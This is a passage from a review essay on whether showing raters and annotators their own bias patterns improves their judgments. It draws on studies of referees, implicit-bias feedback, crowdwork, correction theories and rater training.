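Professional basketball referees learned of a gap in actual decisions, but only for the profession as a whole. A study by Price and Wolfers had found that players in the National Basketball Association (NBA) received more fouls when the referees were of a different race. The study made the front page of the *New York Times* in May 2007, and star players and the league's commissioner commented on it. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, working paper 2014, journal article 2018) examined what happened to the gap afterward.

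They compared the number of fouls called on a player by crews entirely of another racial group with the number called by crews entirely of the player's own group. They adjusted for differences in how often players commit fouls and how often referees call them.

| Seasons | Extra fouls per 48 minutes from other-race crews | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002, the original study | 0.18 | 0.06 |
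| 2003–2006, before the publicity | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2010, after the publicity | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The original gap was about 4% of the average number of fouls. It stayed about the same until the publicity, though it should have shrunk in the seasons from 2003 to 2006 if it had been a fluke.

The unadjusted averages show the same change. Before the publicity, white players received 0.73 more fouls per 48 minutes than black players when no referee was white, and 0.44 more when all three were. Afterwards the differences were 0.48 and 0.47, so the gap no longer seemed to depend on the referees' race.

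The evidence for a change is weaker than these averages suggest. The drop of 0.23 fouls had a standard error of 0.13, so it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The margin of error for the later seasons also includes a gap almost as large as the original one. Every referee could hear the news, so the researchers had no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

Pope and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The referees who left after 2006 had been no more biased than those who stayed, and the new ones were no less biased. The league did not start using more mixed-race crews. Its administrators also denied having discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The researchers concluded that individual referees had probably changed how they made decisions once they knew about the bias.

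But the referees heard about a gap across their profession, not their own figures. Players, reporters and fans heard about it too and could watch for it. The referees may have changed because they understood themselves better or because the public was paying attention. Pope and colleagues leave open whether private feedback to each referee would have had the same effect. An employer who privately shows raters a team-wide gap would be repeating what happened in 2007 without the public attention.

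The data also can't show whether the calls became more accurate. Referees could have removed the gap by calling fewer undeserved fouls on players of another race or by calling more of them on players of their own.

### Defensive reactions to test scores

People who learn that a test has found them biased often question the test. Rothman, Vitriol and Moskowitz (2022), in *Internal conflict and prejudice-regulation*, studied this reaction in two samples of white Americans, 507 people in all. The participants took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) on race. A randomly chosen group then read that they had a racial bias, regardless of their scores, while the others received no feedback. The group that received feedback rated the test as less valid, credible and objective than the others did.

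Participants who reported strong positive and negative emotions at the same time reacted less defensively. Less defensive participants were also more aware of bias in themselves and others. However, the researchers did not assign people's emotions at random, so calmer or more open-minded people may have differed in both respects. They also measured opinions rather than later decisions about other people.

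Calling these reactions defensive assumes that participants should have believed the feedback. In this experiment it was false by design, so they had good reason to doubt it. The same problem arises with real scores. Replication Index's *Interpreting discrepancies between Self-Perceptions and IAT scores* (2022) criticises a study of visitors to the IAT's public website that described people as defensive when they resisted results that differed from their stated attitudes. Replication Index argues elsewhere that in most such cases the score is more likely to be wrong than the person. Among the Italian teachers, two versions of the test had a correlation of only 0.28, so some scepticism about a single score is reasonable.

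People may act on a test result even if they doubt the test. On average, the Italian teachers changed the grades they gave, but the researchers did not ask whether the teachers believed their test scores.

### Seeing one's own decisions as an algorithm's

Feedback on a rater's own decisions avoids the question of whether a test predicts behaviour, but raters may still not see bias in it. People tend to notice bias in other people's judgments more readily than in their own, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Carey Morewedge explains that when people examine their own decisions, they look for conscious thoughts about race or gender and usually find none. They can't see other people's thoughts, so they judge others by the decisions themselves. A manager may feel sure of having hired on merit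 alone, while a colleague sees that everyone hired was a white man.

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested whether people see their own decisions more clearly when an algorithm seems to have made them. In nine experiments, participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. They saw relevant information, such as star ratings, and an irrelevant detail that could bias them. The detail was either a photograph showing the driver's age, gender and attractiveness, or a name suggesting that the host was black or white.

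Participants then saw a summary of ratings and learned which detail might have influenced those ratings. Some saw their own ratings, some saw ratings from an algorithm trained on theirs, and some saw their own ratings but were falsely told that an algorithm had made them. They then judged how much the detail had affected the ratings.

People saw more bias in ratings when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm, even when those ratings were identical to their own. A cash bonus for matching the judgment of another participant who had seen the same ratings did not remove the difference. The people most prone to the bias blind spot were also the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm.

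A general distrust of algorithms probably doesn't explain this result. Participants saw as much bias in other people's ratings as in those of an algorithm trained on their own, and saw less only in their own ratings. They also saw no more influence from legitimate information, such as star ratings, in the algorithm's decisions than in their own.

In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings they had just examined. All saw their own ratings, but the researchers told some participants that the ratings came from an algorithm. These participants made more corrections, and their final ratings were less biased. Showing people a summary of their own decisions can therefore lead to fairer ratings, at least if they also know which detail should not count and don't think the summary describes them. But participants were revising old ratings, which is easier than avoiding the same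 bias in new ones. According to *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* in Advanced Science News, Morewedge considers the work to be at an early stage.

An employer could use the idea without deceiving anyone, because participants also saw more bias in real algorithms trained on their ratings. It could train a simple model on one rater's labels, have the model label pairs of texts that differ only in a name, and show the rater the results. The model would need enough labels to learn the rater's actual tendencies, or the results would reflect the model's errors instead of the rater's.

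## Self-assessment, reminders and practice in crowdwork

Training a model on one rater's labels and measuring that rater's severity or bias both require many labels. Many crowdworkers do a few minutes of work for one employer and then move on, so the employer may never have enough labels for a reliable report. It can still ask workers to check their own work, remind them to set their opinions aside, or make them pause before answering, because none of these requires statistics about the worker.

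### Checking one's own work against a list

Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, tested self-assessment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers wrote reviews of six products they owned, for $1.50 in total. They first read instructions with the main criteria and good and bad examples. The researchers assigned them in rotation to three groups. One group wrote the reviews without any assessment. The second scored each of their own reviews and ticked which of ten desirable features it had, such as "I compared this product to others". The third received the same form filled in by an expert, who could add comments. Workers in both assessment groups could revise their reviews.

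The expert also rated every original review from 1 to 9, without knowing which group the worker was in.

| | No assessment | Self-assessment | Expert assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers analysed | 49 | 20 | 36 |
| Average rating | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Change in rating from one review to the next | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Dropout | 47% | 78% | 61% |

Self-assessment and expert assessment both produced better reviews than no assessment, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Workers who assessed themselves also improved as they went along. The improvement with expert assessment was only borderline significant, and workers without assessment did not improve.

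The self-assessors overrated their reviews, giving them an average of 7.9 against the expert's 6.1, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.20. Going through the list still seems to have helped them. This fits the lens model experiments, because the list gives information about the task by describing what a good review contains. Workers without assessment had read much the same advice once, at the start, but nobody asked them to apply it after each review.

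Workers who revised a review after an expert's assessment added 137 characters on average, compared with 84 after self-assessment, perhaps because some feared losing their pay. An independent copy editor rated revised reviews slightly higher than the originals (5.87 versus 5.58), but the gain was no larger with expert assessment than with self-assessment. The expert spent about 60 hours on the assessments, so self-assessment was much cheaper.

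The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Dow and colleagues report the overall difference between the three groups as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053. Their pairwise comparisons treat each review as independent, although each worker wrote several, which overstates the certainty of the results. When 408 other crowdworkers rated the reviews, their ratings did not differ between the groups.

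Dropout is a bigger problem. Suppose half the workers are careful and write reviews rated 7, and the other half are careless and write reviews rated 5, for an average of 6. If self-assessment annoys half of the careless workers into quitting, the average rises to 6.3 even though no one has written a better review. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their result. Dropout explains the steady improvement among self-assessors less convincingly, because that analysis follows the same workers from one review to the next. But the workers who stayed may have been the most willing to learn.

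It is also unclear whether the result applies to labelling. A writer who notices that a review lacks a comparison with other products can add one. A rater can use a checklist to confirm that they did every step, such as verifying the dates in both answers, but it won't show them that they misjudged which answer was clearer. Self-assessment is therefore more likely to catch skipped steps than biased judgments.

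### Strong opinions and reminders

A rater may follow every step and still be influenced by a strong opinion. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2018) proposed a way to measure this influence. Workers read statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, with two statements on each side of each topic. Following written guidelines, they label the wording of each statement as "biased" or "neutral", or answer "I don't know". They then say how strongly they agree with a central claim about each topic, such as "Abortion should be legal". Because the question about their opinions comes last, it can't affect their labels.

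In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) found that workers called a slanted statement neutral more often if they agreed with it, as the researchers had expected.

The design can give each worker a measure of their own bias. A worker with an opinion on all ten topics will agree with 20 statements and disagree with 20. If they call 14 of the statements they agree with neutral, but only 8 of those they disagree with, the gap is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is about 15 points, so the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large. Even an unbiased worker could have a gap, since the statements on one side may really be more slanted. Comparing how supporters and opponents label the same statement avoids this problem, because both groups judge identical wording and the gap should be zero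 if they are unbiased.

This kind of gap is different from a general tendency to see bias. Hube and colleagues describe an earlier study in which conservative workers saw more bias than moderates in both liberal and conservative statements. Such a worker could call most statements biased and still have no gap between the ones they agree with and the ones they don't.

The 2018 paper lists three possible remedies. An employer could balance the number of workers on each side of a topic, give less weight to strongly biased workers, or make workers aware of their biases. Balancing stops the result from depending on which side has more workers, but the labels can still be wrong. If a slanted statement seems neutral to 70% of supporters and 40% of opponents, an average of 55% of an evenly split panel will call it neutral. Giving less weight to biased workers requires identifying them, which is difficult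 with a standard error of 15 points.

Of the three approaches, only making workers aware of their biases is meant to change how they judge. A personal warning would rely on the same uncertain figure. A general reminder avoids that problem but also reaches people whose opinions do not affect their labels. The Italian teachers with no measured association favoured immigrants after reading that everyone is biased, so a reminder can create a gap as well as close one.

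### Pausing, reconsidering and seeing a suggestion

Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, compared several ways of making workers think again. American crowdworkers read short profiles of real criminal defendants, which included race, age, current charge and number of earlier charges. They estimated the risk that each defendant would reoffend within two years and earned a bonus for accuracy. The researchers treated any estimate above 50% as a prediction of reoffending. They ran the experiment twice, with 949 and 910 workers, and randomly assigned each worker to one of seven conditions:

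- Control: the worker gave one estimate, with no prompt or feedback.
- Pause: after a first estimate, the worker spent at least 15 seconds reconsidering the case, then gave a final one.
- Opposite answer: the worker considered whether the risk could be on the other side of 50%, and picked out facts that supported this.
- Opposite race: the worker also estimated the risk for an invented defendant who differed only in race.
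- Earlier workers: the worker saw what most earlier workers had predicted for the same defendant.
- Model: the worker saw the estimate of a statistical model that wrongly predicted reoffending about equally often for black and white defendants.
- True outcome: after answering, the worker learned whether the defendant had reoffended.

No condition made workers significantly more accurate than any other, even when workers reflected or learned the outcomes. Median accuracy stayed below 60% in every condition, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

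The conditions did change how strict the workers were. In the first experiment, where half the defendants of each race had reoffended, workers who paused or saw the model's estimate predicted reoffending less often than the control group, though both differences were only just significant. In the second, where reoffending was more common among the black defendants, workers who paused predicted it slightly more often. An employer therefore can't count on a pause to make raters either more lenient or more strict.

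Duan and colleagues suggest that workers moved toward whatever they were shown. Earlier workers had predicted reoffending more often than the control group did, and the model had predicted it less often. But workers who saw the model's estimate also looked at the case a second time, unlike the control group. The second look may explain some of their leniency, since the pause had a similar effect in the first experiment. It can't be the only influence, because workers who saw earlier workers' predictions also looked twice and did not become more lenient.

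The control group treated black and white defendants almost equally on ordinary cases, so there was little unfairness to correct. But before the first experiment, the researchers had also picked out 17 profiles on which the shares of black and white raters in an earlier group who predicted reoffending differed by at least 50 percentage points. Each worker in the first experiment judged eight of these profiles, balanced by race and outcome, so the right target is to predict reoffending equally often for black and white defendants. The table shows how many percentage points more often workers predicted it for black defendants than for white ones, grouped by the workers' scores on a short test of whether people question an intuitive but wrong answer.

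| Condition | Low scorers on the test | High scorers on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.0 | 24.6 |
| Pause | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| Opposite answer | 10.2 | 24.6 |
| Opposite race | 4.9 | 23.7 |
| Earlier workers | 6.9 | 29.9 |
| Model | −3.0 | 6.5 |
| True outcome | 2.0 | 19.2 |

Imagining the same defendant with a different race is a very direct reminder of racial bias, yet it hardly changed the gap, while the model's estimate nearly removed it. Surprisingly, the gap was largest among the workers who seemed most inclined to think carefully, and the researchers do not know why. The conditions differed significantly only among these workers.

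The result for the model calls for some caution. Across all workers, the gap was significantly smaller with the model than with earlier workers' predictions or either of the "opposite" prompts, but Duan and colleagues do not report a significant difference from the control group. Only five of the 17 defendants had reoffended, and two of those five were white, so comparisons of how often workers missed a reoffender depend on very few people. Some of the narrowing may also come from leniency, since a worker who predicts reoffending for almost nobody has almost no gap.

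More importantly, workers saw the model's estimate for the defendant they were judging. They could become fairer by moving toward it, without learning anything about their own habits, and the experiment did not test what they would do once the estimates stopped. The experiment is therefore evidence about advice rather than pattern feedback. Convenience can also influence whether people accept a suggestion. In an experiment in Beck's dissertation *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), annotators were less likely to correct a suggested label if reporting an error required them to supply the right value.

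### Labels that change without a report

Annotators' labels can change a good deal even without feedback on their judgment. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026) followed 25 people who looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. They included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. Together they labelled 150 dialogues twice.

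In the second round, annotators kept on average only about 65% of their original labels for each technique. They kept 75% for "door-in-the-face", which means making a large request so that a smaller one seems reasonable, and only 41% for "liking", which is vaguer. An employer who compared totals would have missed nearly all of these changes, because the total number of technique labels only fell from 1,821 to 1,816.

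Annotators also became faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and their average certainty about their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Yet they rated the work as more demanding the second time and were less satisfied with their performance. Agreement between annotators hardly changed (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, went from 0.319 to 0.327).

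It is harder to say whether the labels improved. The researchers had no answer key, so they gave a language model 30 examples from either the first or the last round and tested it on the dialogues from the middle round. The overlap between the model's labels and the annotators' labels, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.521 with first-round examples and 0.536 with last-round examples. But the same annotators had produced the test labels. If they settled into new conventions after the first round, their last-round labels would match the middle round better whether or not those conventions were right.

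Practice may not be the only cause of these changes. After the first round, the annotators attended a session where they got answers to questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings, without discussing particular dialogues. Some of the changes may also be ordinary inconsistency. *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability*, a study of hate-speech labelling, found that people agreed with their own earlier labels less than dataset builders usually assume.

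Another study in Beck's dissertation found that annotators became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. The effect was small but statistically significant. They may have become used to offensive language, or tired, or better at recognising harmless cases. The drift alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether the later labels were more accurate.

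### What the comparison group has to share

Unlike regression to the mean, drift and practice can affect every rater, even those with average figures, and a fresh baseline doesn't remove them. Researchers need to know how much labels would have changed anyway, so they subtract the change in an untreated group:

effect of the report = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Here T is the average for raters who received the report and C is the average for raters who did not. Suppose an employer sends a random half of its raters a report saying that they flag too many posts as hateful. The share of posts they flag falls from 30% to 25%, while the share flagged by the other raters falls from 30% to 27%. The report therefore accounts for only 2 of the 5 points. If every rater had received the report, the employer would have credited the report with all 5.

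Practice does not always lead to improvement, so an employer can't subtract a standard amount for it from workers' gains. In the product review experiment, workers without assessment wrote no better at the end than at the beginning. The comparison group has to do the same task, with the same items in a similar order and the same breaks.

The comparison group should also see the same screens. Beck found that labels in a hate-speech task depended on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two, so an employer who redesigns the page to fit a report could change the labels through the layout alone. The report also interrupts the work, and in the first recidivism experiment a 15-second pause changed how strict people were. To separate the effect of the report's content from that of the interruption, researchers can give another group a pause of the same length without showing them anything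 about their own labels.

Researchers should compare how many raters quit in each group and how good their work was before they left. If a report drives away careless raters, the average quality of the remaining labels will rise. The employer may welcome that, but it wouldn't show that the report had taught anyone to judge better.

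## Correcting too much, or correcting what was not wrong

A comparison group can show whether a report changed raters' labels, but the labels may not have needed changing. A rater who picks the longer answer in most pairs may favour length, or may have had a batch in which the longer answers were usually better.

### One rater and 100 pairs

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers. The longer answer is better in 60 of them, and the rater picks it in 65.

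| | Longer answer is better (60 pairs) | Shorter answer is better (40 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater picks the longer (65) | 52 right | 13 wrong |
| Rater picks the shorter (35) | 8 wrong | 27 right |

The rater gets 79 of the labels right (52 + 27). The employer then reports that the rater chose the longer answer in 65% of pairs. The rater assumes that an unbiased person would choose it half the time, so the rater goes back and switches 15 picks from the longer answer to the shorter one.

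If the switches fall at random among the 65 longer picks, about 12 of them make a right label wrong and 3 fix an error, which leaves 70 labels right. If the rater switches the errors first, 13 switches fix an error and 2 make a right label wrong, which leaves 90 right. The report is the same in both cases. Given a target, the rater can work out from the 65% figure how many labels to change, but not which ones.

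Switching a choice between two answers helps only if the first choice was more likely wrong than right. Only one in five of this rater's picks of the longer answer is wrong. To avoid losing accuracy, at least half of the picks the rater switches would have to be wrong, which is two and a half times the rate expected from switching at random. Switching the least certain picks first may not be enough to prevent a loss. If the 15 least certain picks are right 60% of the time, switching them all makes 9 right labels wrong and corrects 6 wrong ones.

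Signal detection theory gives an estimate between the two extremes. If picking the longer answer counts as a yes, the rater has 87% hits (52 of 60) and 33% false alarms (13 of 40). That makes d′ about 1.56 and c about −0.33, a lean toward the longer answer. Suppose the rater reacts to the report by demanding more evidence before picking the longer answer, without getting any better or worse at judging. The same 100 pairs would then produce these results, along with those for stronger and weaker leans:

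| Longer answer picked | Labels right |
|---|---|
| 77 | 76 |
| 65 (the rater's record) | 79 |
| 63 (the best possible threshold) | 79 |
| 60 | 79 |
| 50 | 77 |
| 41 | 73 |

The rater's lean toward longer answers was almost exactly right for this batch. When the longer answer is usually better, a rater who can't decide does best to pick it, so the best threshold produces slightly more than 60 longer picks. Cutting the share of longer picks to 50% means about two fewer correct labels, and overshooting to 41% means six fewer. A rater with the same ability who picked the longer answer 77 times would gain only about three correct labels by correcting the lean. To get far above 79 correct labels, the rater has to become better at telling good answers from bad ones.

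### Correcting by one's own theory

The rater in the example overcorrects because of a belief about what an unbiased record looks like. Social psychologists have a general account of this. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, set out the flexible correction model, which Wegener and Petty had developed earlier in the decade. According to the model, people correct a judgment for bias only if they

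1. are willing and able to look for possible biases,
2. find something that may be biasing them,
3. have a theory about which way it pushes their judgment and how far, and
4. are willing and able to adjust the judgment by that amount.

Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014), in *The Flexible Correction Model*, call the beliefs in the third step naive theories of bias. Their accuracy determines the outcome. In simplified form,

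remaining bias = actual bias − bias the person believes in

A marker who scores essays half a grade too low, but corrects as if the error were a full grade, will end up half a grade too generous. An unbiased marker who corrects for an imagined half-grade bias will end up with a half-grade bias in the other direction. And a marker who is too generous but believes they are too harsh will become even more generous.

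Petty and Wegener's group tested the model on persuasion. In the first of two experiments, 120 students at Ohio State University read an interview with a college official who had once worked at the rival University of Michigan. The official either praised Ohio State's students or disparaged them. The students then read a speech in which the same official gave either strong or weak arguments for compulsory final-year exams. Before giving their own opinion of the exams, half the students read an instruction not to let anything other than the speech, such as their opinion of the speaker, influence their ratings.

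Without the instruction, students liked the exams better when the speaker was likable (0.18 on a standardised scale, compared with −0.35 when the speaker was dislikable), though the difference was only borderline significant. With the instruction, they liked the exams slightly better when the speaker was dislikable (0.23, compared with −0.07). Strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones by about the same amount with or without the instruction, so the students had adjusted their opinions without weighing the arguments more carefully. A rater who reacts to a report this way will push scores up or down without reading the answers more closely.

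In the second experiment, some students had good reason to read carefully, because the exams might start the following year. The others read that the exams were ten years away, and they had to keep a seven-digit number in mind while reading. Without a correction instruction, the inattentive readers rated the likable speaker's proposal 12.1 and the dislikable speaker's 6.0, on a scale from −16 to 16. The careful readers' ratings were much closer, at 9.0 and 8.4. But when the researchers asked students to set aside their feelings about the speaker, careful readers corrected as much as inattentive ones did. Since the careful readers had shown almost no bias, they ended up more persuaded by the speaker they disliked. Petty and colleagues conclude that people remove the bias they think they have, whatever its real size.

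This experiment had only 56 students, seven in each of eight conditions. Two groups of seven are too small to show that careful readers had no bias, and the difference between careful and inattentive readers was only borderline significant. The shift after the instruction is better supported because it appeared in both experiments.

Other research suggests that people often adjust too far. *Overcorrection* reports an experiment in which participants compared two job candidates. Each had two positive letters of recommendation, but one also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. Participants preferred the candidate with the negative letter, although the valid information about both was the same. Similarly, a rater who tries to correct for the appeal of a long answer could mark it below an equally good short one. But a 1994 review that Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes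 found that drawing attention to a bias had removed it in some studies, reduced it in others, reversed it in others, and sometimes changed nothing.

Petty and Wegener's students saw no figures about their own judgments, and a rater who does see one has less to guess about. In the second Italian grading experiment, teachers with no measured stereotype favoured immigrants after a general message about bias, but apparently not after also seeing their own score. A severity report based on reliable expert scores leaves even less room for a mistaken theory. A rater shown the 65% figure, however, still has to guess the right share.

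Some raters may not try to correct. Partway through the second experiment, Michigan beat Ohio State's previously undefeated football team. Students who took part after the game reported making much less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker than those who took part before it (4.9 versus 7.5 on an 11-point scale), and the instruction had no effect on them. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis and suggested that people may not correct for strong feelings that seem justified. Raters who judge material they find morally offensive may respond to a report in the same way.

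### Training raters to avoid errors

Employers ran into the same problem when they trained managers to rate staff. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, traces this training to the 1940s. The training focused on leniency and on halo error, which means letting a general impression of someone influence the score for every quality, making the scores too similar. Trainers explained the errors and told managers to avoid them.

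In *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, Latham, Wexley and Pursell randomly assigned 60 managers to a workshop, a group discussion or a control group. Managers in the workshop rated a videotaped candidate and learned how prone they were to each rating error, which is close to showing annotators their own judgment patterns. They made fewer of these errors than the discussion group, and the benefit remained six months later.

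Raters who make fewer recognised errors are not necessarily more accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers need to know how good the performance was. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) used videotapes of actors whose scripts fixed how well they did each part of a job. According to Stamoulis, only three published studies of error training had measured accuracy by 1981, and none found an improvement. In one, Bernardin and Pence (1980), the trained raters became less accurate.

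The usual explanation is that the raters had learned a new response habit. They had heard that high scores suggest leniency and that similar scores suggest halo, so they gave lower scores and spread them out. Suppose an employee deserves 6 for punctuality, 6 for care and 5 for teamwork on a seven-point scale. An untrained manager gives 6, 6 and 6, and is wrong by one point in total. A trained manager gives 5, 3 and 4, which looks less lenient and shows less halo but is wrong by five points. Some employees are good at everything, and a rater who avoids giving uniformly high scores will misrate them.

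The purpose of the training was also obvious, so raters may have given the scores they thought the experimenters wanted. Raters who receive a report from an employer may feel the same pressure. If the report shows only how often they gave high scores or picked the longer response, the easiest way to comply is to change how often they do it.

Bernardin and Pence's result shows that error training can do harm, but it may not be typical. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* describes error training as having virtually no effect on accuracy. Most of this training consisted of general warnings. A personal report could show raters whose scores are already balanced that they have nothing to change. It would be riskier for a manager with an unusually good team, because the team's high scores would look like leniency.

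### Training raters in a shared standard

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed teaching raters what good and bad performance looks like instead of which rating errors to avoid. In this method, which became known as frame-of-reference training, raters first learn what each quality on the form means and which behaviour belongs at each level. They then rate practice examples, and the trainer gives them the correct ratings and the reasons. A rater who scored an employee too high for teamwork learns which behaviour deserved a lower score and can look for it in the next person.

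Several studies in the 1980s found that training raters in accuracy made their ratings more accurate. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) compared accuracy training with error training among 108 raters. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate, while error training reduced halo without improving accuracy. Raters who received both did worse than those who received only accuracy training.

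This seems to conflict with the experiment on estimating incomes, in which people did best when they saw their own cue weights along with the right ones. But in Pulakos's experiment, error training added a warning about how ratings should look, and raters who follow such a warning can drift from the standard they have just learned. So a report given alongside a standard may help raters if it shows where they depart from that standard, and make them less accurate if it shows only that their scores are high or similar to one another. No experiment has compared these two kinds of report directly.

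Stamoulis's own experiment also found that frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate and more reliable. It used a method that splits accuracy into four parts:

- Elevation is whether the rater's overall average is right, which is a matter of severity.
- Differential elevation is whether the rater ranks and spaces people correctly overall.
- Stereotype accuracy is whether the rater knows which qualities are strong or weak in the group as a whole.
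- Differential accuracy is whether the rater identifies each person's particular strengths and weaknesses.

Stamoulis reports gains in the last three, which an adjustment for severity can't correct.

Stamoulis also expected the two kinds of training to suit different raters. Raters with unusual standards would gain most from learning the shared one, while error training would harm raters who were already doing well. The accuracy results did not support these predictions, although the reliability of ratings after error training gave some support. An employer therefore has little evidence for restricting standard-based training to raters with unusual patterns.

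For someone comparing AI answers, the equivalent would be a set of example pairs, already judged, with reasons such as "the longer answer repeats itself and gets a date wrong, so the shorter one is better". The rater in the example could use those reasons to find some of the 13 pairs in which they wrongly picked the longer answer. But this training makes raters accurate only relative to the chosen standard, so they will also learn any mistakes in it.

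### Feedback that draws attention to the self

Error training is one of many kinds of feedback that can make performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* combined 607 estimates of feedback's effect, based on 23,663 observations. According to CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, the analysis covered 131 controlled studies and 12,652 participants. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it, but it made performance worse in more than one-third of cases.

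Those two figures imply that the effects varied widely between situations. If the effects followed a bell curve with an average of 0.41 and a third of them below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the average. Kluger and DeNisi found that neither chance nor the difference between good and bad news could explain this variation, so an employer can't count on making a report safe by wording it as praise.

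Their explanation is that feedback helps less as it moves attention toward the self. They distinguish three levels of attention: the details of how to do the task, the effort to do it well, and wider concerns that include self-image. People normally attend to the task, and feedback can move their attention either way. A rater who reads "posts that quote an insult in order to criticise it are not toxic" will think about posts, but one who reads "you flag more posts in this dialect than other raters do" may wonder whether they look prejudiced and avoid flagging the next post in that dialect, whatever it contains.

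The theory fits the risk of overcorrection, but Kluger and DeNisi tested it by comparing studies that also differed in other ways. Their average effect of 0.41 is also a poor forecast for pattern feedback, because most of the feedback they analyzed told people how well they were doing. Showing a rater how often they picked the longer option doesn't tell them whether their labels were good. The more relevant lesson is that an employer should expect results to vary and test a report before sending it to everyone.

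### Changing choices in order to teach an AI

People may also change their choices when they learn what those choices are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers that gave them between $1 and $6, half supposedly from people and half from an AI.

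In the first experiment, which recruited 217 people, a randomly chosen group learned that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. A picture of a webcam reminded them of this during each round. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group, by about 0.36 standard deviations. Those offers were worth little, since participants received 5% of their earnings from one round drawn at random. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was drawn and nothing otherwise.

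Participants might have rejected low offers to get better ones later. A second experiment, with 339 people, tested this by telling one group that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. This group rejected low offers about as often as those who expected to meet the AI themselves. Both groups rejected them more often than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. They also rejected somewhat more of the fairer offers, mainly those of $4.

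*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this work to five experiments and examined whether the change lasted. The researchers invited participants back to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers describe this as a habit, but participants may instead have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent.

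It is also unclear why people changed their behavior. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports that reading. In it, the AI would learn how to respond to proposals that participants made in a later session, so people who wanted more money should have taught it to accept low offers. They rejected low offers anyway, which suggests they acted on intuition rather than calculation.

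These experiments show that people changed their choices, but not that the new choices were worse, because there is no right answer to how small an offer to accept. They also involved money and fairness, and the 2023 participants did not know how the AI would use their responses. Professional raters usually know that their labels train AI models, so any effect of knowing this is probably present before they see a report. A report could strengthen that effect by reminding them. A rater who reads "your preference for long answers will make the model wordy" may start choosing the answer they want the model to imitate, even when they prefer the other one.

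The lasting change can hide a report's effect in some studies. To use fewer participants, researchers sometimes give people a treatment, withdraw it and use the later results as the comparison. If raters keep their new habit after the report stops, their later labels will resemble the treated ones and the report will seem to have had no effect. Withdrawing a report that turns out to be wrong may also fail to restore the raters' earlier way of labeling. Petty and colleagues suggest that corrections can become less conscious with practice, so raters who have corrected thousands of labels may not notice that they are still doing it.

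### Telling correction from overcorrection

An employer with known answers can look for overcorrection by counting errors in each direction separately. In the 100-pair example, the rater who demanded more evidence and cut longer picks to 50% went from 21 errors to about 23, a change that would be easy to dismiss as chance. But errors on the 60 pairs where the longer answer was better roughly doubled, from 8 to almost 17, while errors on the other 40 pairs fell from 13 to fewer than 7.

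A more useful report would use the same counts to tell the rater, "You missed the better answer in 13 of the 40 pairs where it was shorter, and in 8 of the 60 where it was longer." The rater can then see that they wrongly chose the longer answer in some pairs and the shorter one in others, so a blanket rule against long answers will create new errors. The rater still needs to see some of the pairs, with reasons, to learn what went wrong.

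Another option is to test raters on a batch in which the longer answer is better in exactly half the pairs. An unbiased rater should pick the longer answer in 50% of these pairs, and the rater from the example would be expected to pick it in about 60%, which would reveal a real lean. But removing that lean with a neutral threshold would raise accuracy on the balanced batch only from about 77% to 78%. The same threshold would lower accuracy from 79% to about 78% on the original batch, where longer answers are usually better.

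## When raters become more alike

A rater who corrects too much spoils only their own labels, but when a whole team receives reports, many raters may move toward the same figure and their labels become more alike. This doesn't always happen. Among the Swedish teachers, the measured gaps in severity grew after training. Whether greater similarity is an improvement depends on why the raters disagreed and how the employer uses their labels.

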